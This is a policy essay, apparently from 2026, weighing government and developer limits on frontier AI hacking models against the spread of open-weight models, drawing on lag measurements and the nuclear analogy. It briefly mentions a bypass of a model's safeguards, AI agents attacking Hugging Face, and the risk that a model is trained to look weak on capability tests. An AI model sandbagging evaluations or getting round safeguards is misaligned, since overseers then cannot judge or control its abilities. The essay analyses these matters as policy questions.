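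Ten days later the government showed that it could stop a release anyway, by using its export control powers to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the order gave no details of the danger. The company understood that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards, but said that the method had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

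The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the standoff as ending in a "fragile truce". Anthropic had added new safeguards, and the company told the Free Press Journal that government testers found them "extraordinarily strong". Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

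Officials finished the voluntary review framework by early August but shared it only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, because a developer could otherwise train a model to look weak on them. But officials could publish the deadlines and the grounds for objecting to a release without that risk.

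The review also shortens defenders' head start. If an open model will match a new closed one in four months, making trusted partners wait 30 days for the closed one uses up about a quarter of that head start. The loss is smaller if rivals learn by studying the released model, because the wait then delays them too.

### Open weights in China and the United States

Reviews of closed models do not affect models that anyone can download. Z.ai, a Chinese company, published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that GLM-5.2 came out while the Trump administration was still debating how to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

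The American framework does not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Among American companies, OpenAI released an open model in 2025 and Google released one in April 2026, though the strongest open models are now Chinese. The Chinese government has let its companies publish these models, so in practice both countries mostly let developers decide whether to publish.

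A bill in Congress, the CHINA FIREWALL Act, would ban Chinese open-weight models from US government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. That might protect the government from hidden faults in the models, but it would not stop a criminal from using the models to attack a hospital.

### How far open models lag

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. In May 2026, it found that since January the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. AISI tested only the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, in two ways.

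In one test, the models had five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before it. The other test used simulated computer networks and included a 32-step attack on a company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to carry out. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier.

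AISI's headline range of four to seven months slightly understates how far DeepSeek lags behind closed models. On the 32-step attack, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model from seven months earlier that was not among the best at hacking even then. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so the results do not show how either model would do against a well-protected company.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several other estimates, including one for hacking from October.

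| Source | Published | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Simulated 32-step attack | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2, at least 7 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

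AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its own figures the lag in hacking is getting shorter. Epoch AI's October estimate doesn't confirm that trend, but it is based on different tests. The newsletter Interconnects cautions that Epoch AI and the US government both test models in simple, standard set-ups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use.

An open developer could need longer than the measured lag to catch up. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap it found to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. An open developer improving at OpenAI's pace would need about eight months to close it.

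### Comparing the lag with the nuclear monopoly

The American nuclear monopoly lasted 49 months, about twelve times as long as a four-month lag and seven times as long as a seven-month one. But the monopoly ended when a second country had the bomb, and by that standard Anthropic hardly had a lead in hacking. AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within the same month.

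However, OpenAI also restricts its models, so its success did not make the same skills available to everyone. For people who defend computer systems, the more important date is when someone releases an equally capable model without safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, or about 8 to 14 months after the limited release of Mythos Preview, and warned that they could release them without safeguards.

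The evidence up to October fits this forecast. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the best open hacking model in Epoch AI's October comparison. Six or seven months earlier, in January or February, Mythos Preview was not yet available outside Anthropic's circle. The limited release had therefore given defenders at least four months with a tool that no open model matched.

Rivals were behind because they had not yet built an equivalent, and they would have been just as far behind if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April. The access limits gave defenders a head start by keeping attackers from buying the new skill on the day the model came out.

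### What defenders can do with the time

Whether a head start is long enough depends on how long the defences take. If a defence takes 12 months and attackers get the skill after four, people are exposed for eight months. A seven-month head start reduces that to five months, and a 49-month head start eliminates it. A defence that takes three months would be ready in all three cases.

Defenders can do some of the work on software within a few months, such as scanning important programs, repairing the worst flaws, and turning off equipment they cannot repair. Anthropic says models now find flaws so quickly that the hard part is checking, reporting and fixing them. If defenders had 10,000 flaws to fix and fixed 1,500 a month, 4,000 of them would be left after four months and none after seven, though defenders would also keep finding new ones.

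Open-source projects often publish a fix before users receive the update, and attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. For flaws like these, defenders have only the few days or weeks between the published fix and the update, however far open models lag behind closed ones.

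Other defences take years. A water company may not be able to replace its control system in seven months, and a country cannot build new vaccine factories in that time. Those projects would have fitted into the 49 months of the nuclear monopoly. But nothing the United States could have done in those months would have made a city safe from an atomic bomb, while repairing a flaw in a computer protects it from attacks that use that flaw, so a month of warning is probably worth more against hackers than it was against the bomb.

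### Toner's case against non-proliferation

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, accepts that terrorists and criminals might use advanced AI to cause a catastrophe. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that trying to keep such models from them indefinitely would fail and would damage freedom. She is replying to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whose strategy for stopping terrorists relies on tracking AI chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models.

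Her argument depends on the difference between two kinds of target. A government that wants to know who is building the most powerful AI, which she calls a frontier target, can watch the few places with enough chips to train it. But an AI model needs a fixed level of skill to help a novice attack a power grid, and reaching that level costs less every year. A government trying to contain that skill has to watch a growing number of people, who need less and less equipment.

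She asks readers to imagine that building a bomb took less uranium each year. At first inspectors could watch mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology has not developed this way, but she thinks AI has.

Recent prices support her. A run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with the older Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. In a separate set of tasks, those that both DeepSeek's model and Opus 4.5 always solved cost $0.28 each with DeepSeek's model and $12.50 with Opus 4.5. Training can also be cheaper than it looks. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said GLM-5.3's improvements over GLM-5.2 came entirely from further training of the same base model. Epoch AI found in 2025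 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the best closed models within a year.

Toner therefore wants governments to treat the time before a skill spreads as an "adaptation buffer", when they know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Preparing for hacking could mean giving infrastructure companies training and building the newest models' skills into ordinary security software. Preparing for engineered diseases could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and detecting outbreaks earlier. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

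She does not claim this will be enough, and she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new dangers arrive within a few years. She also leaves out the danger of an AI system escaping human control, because people have long experience adapting to new weapons in human hands but have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

### Resilience and what it costs

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar proposal a year earlier. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. The paper presents adaptation as a complement to limits on spread, which become harder to enforce as more companies build advanced models.

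Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", also prefer resilience to non-proliferation. They argue, among other things, that a model often lacks the information to determine whether a request is harmful. A request for a persuasive email, for example, could come from a shop or a fraudster. The email provider and the recipient's bank are better placed to stop the fraud, and they can do so whichever model wrote the message.

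Resilience works well against fraud because there are many chances to stop it and each failure does limited harm. It works less well against a new virus, where one failure could kill millions of people. Vaccines and protective equipment would reduce the deaths but probably not prevent them all. Resilience is also expensive, and much of the cost would fall on hospitals, water companies and volunteers who maintain free software, rather than on the developers who created the danger.

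Strict non-proliferation also takes substantial effort. Trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons took an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The essay argues that this was at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. Trying to stop the spread of copies of a model file would take more effort for each success.

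### The objection that AI is for everything

AI Frontiers bases its case against the nuclear model partly on how widely people use AI. Nuclear energy matters most in world politics as a weapon and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while most uses of AI are commercial. AI Frontiers accepts that a model might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but argues that having more people with physics doctorates would also make this easier, and governments do not regulate doctorates as weapons.

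This is a good objection to keeping a whole model from the public. It is weaker against Anthropic's approach, which lets people write software or summarise contracts with Fable 5 but restricts a few subjects. At launch the company said that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but the effect depends on the user's field. A lawyer may never notice the safeguards, while a biologist would have had most of her work sent to a weaker model.

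The restrictions may have become less burdensome since then. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The tasks may not have included much sensitive biology, so the safeguards could still hinder researchers in that field more than they did on this test.

In cybersecurity, misuse is harder to separate from legitimate work. Attackers and defenders both have to find the same flaws, so a filter often cannot distinguish their requests. Anthropic and OpenAI try to solve this by checking who the user is, which is roughly how countries decide who may buy sensitive nuclear equipment.

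AI Frontiers also argues that AI has no threshold like getting the bomb. Even an old atomic bomb changes a country's position, while a model's usefulness increases gradually as it improves. This seems right for a country's economy or army, so denying a country the best model for a few months achieves little. The argument is less convincing for a criminal, because if taking over a power company's network requires 32 steps, a model that can complete only 20 of them may be almost useless.

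### The objection that private companies decide

Gibbons compares the head of an AI company to the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Both can make decisions that endanger millions of people. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order. AI executives answer to investors, and their companies face few consequences for departing from their stated missions. She concludes that companies' goodwill cannot replace rules that apply to all of them.

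Private ownership did not stop the government from controlling access in June, when Anthropic switched off two models the day it received the government's order. The problem was how the government used its power. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a fair and transparent process.

The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* raises the same problem. The think tank, which favours limited government, reports that Emil Michael, a senior White House official for AI, has said the government will probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". If companies face export controls for refusing the review, it is voluntary mostly in name. An essay in Lawfare adds that passing such a review may depend on good relations with officials as much as on safety, and that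 checking models before release misses dangers from those that companies use internally. The attack on Hugging Face is an example of a danger from internal use.

The American AI Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This would protect companies from endless delay, but an understaffed review team could miss the deadline on a dangerous model. The bill also focuses on deployment, so it would do little about how developers use models internally.

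### The objection that defenders need AI too

Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Project Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, or 0.1% of the total if 200,000 need the tools. Big technology companies, which already had large security teams, were among the first members. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program needs help more but is harder to vet.

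Admitting everyone who needs the tools would weaken the restriction. If a developer vetted 200,000 users and wrongly admitted one in a thousand, 200 dangerous users would have the model without its safeguards. The developer could still monitor and ban them, which it couldn't do if they were running open weights on their own computers. Another way to help small organisations is to have vetted users repair widely used software, so that a hospital benefits from an ordinary update without needing access to the model.

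Open models also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. A critic quoted in the same article calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right, since Hugging Face has many skilled engineers and most hospitals have few.

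The June export order shows how a restriction can hurt defenders instead of attackers. Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and GLM-5.2 came out during that time. The partners still had Anthropic's other models, so the damage was probably small, but the order did not limit what attackers could download.

### What a short delay is worth

Toner argues against permanent non-proliferation but supports limited efforts to delay the spread of a dangerous AI capability. She sees value in companies keeping new models private at first, with open equivalents appearing months or years later. She suspects that many people who call for non-proliferation want only a delay of a year or two, and would be more convincing if they said so.

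A delay reduces harm only if defenders use it to prepare, because otherwise it just postpones the same attacks. Funding for repairs and training therefore matters as much as the restriction. Trump's June order provides for some of this by setting up a clearing house to check software flaws, decide which are most urgent and help distribute the fixes.

Limits are easiest to justify for skills that few people need and that could do enormous harm, such as making a virus more infectious. A developer can vet a few thousand biologists much more carefully than hundreds of thousands of security workers, and each month of delay is more valuable because defences against a new disease take longest to build. The measured lags are weak evidence of how long such a limit would last, because AISI's and Epoch AI's closest comparisons are about hacking, and AISI warns against applying its results to other skills.

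Developers should also be ready to lift a limit once an open model can do the same thing equally well. Attackers then no longer need the restricted model, and the limit mainly slows down defenders who obey the rules. Developers and governments could use regular tests of open models, like AISI's, to see when this has happened.
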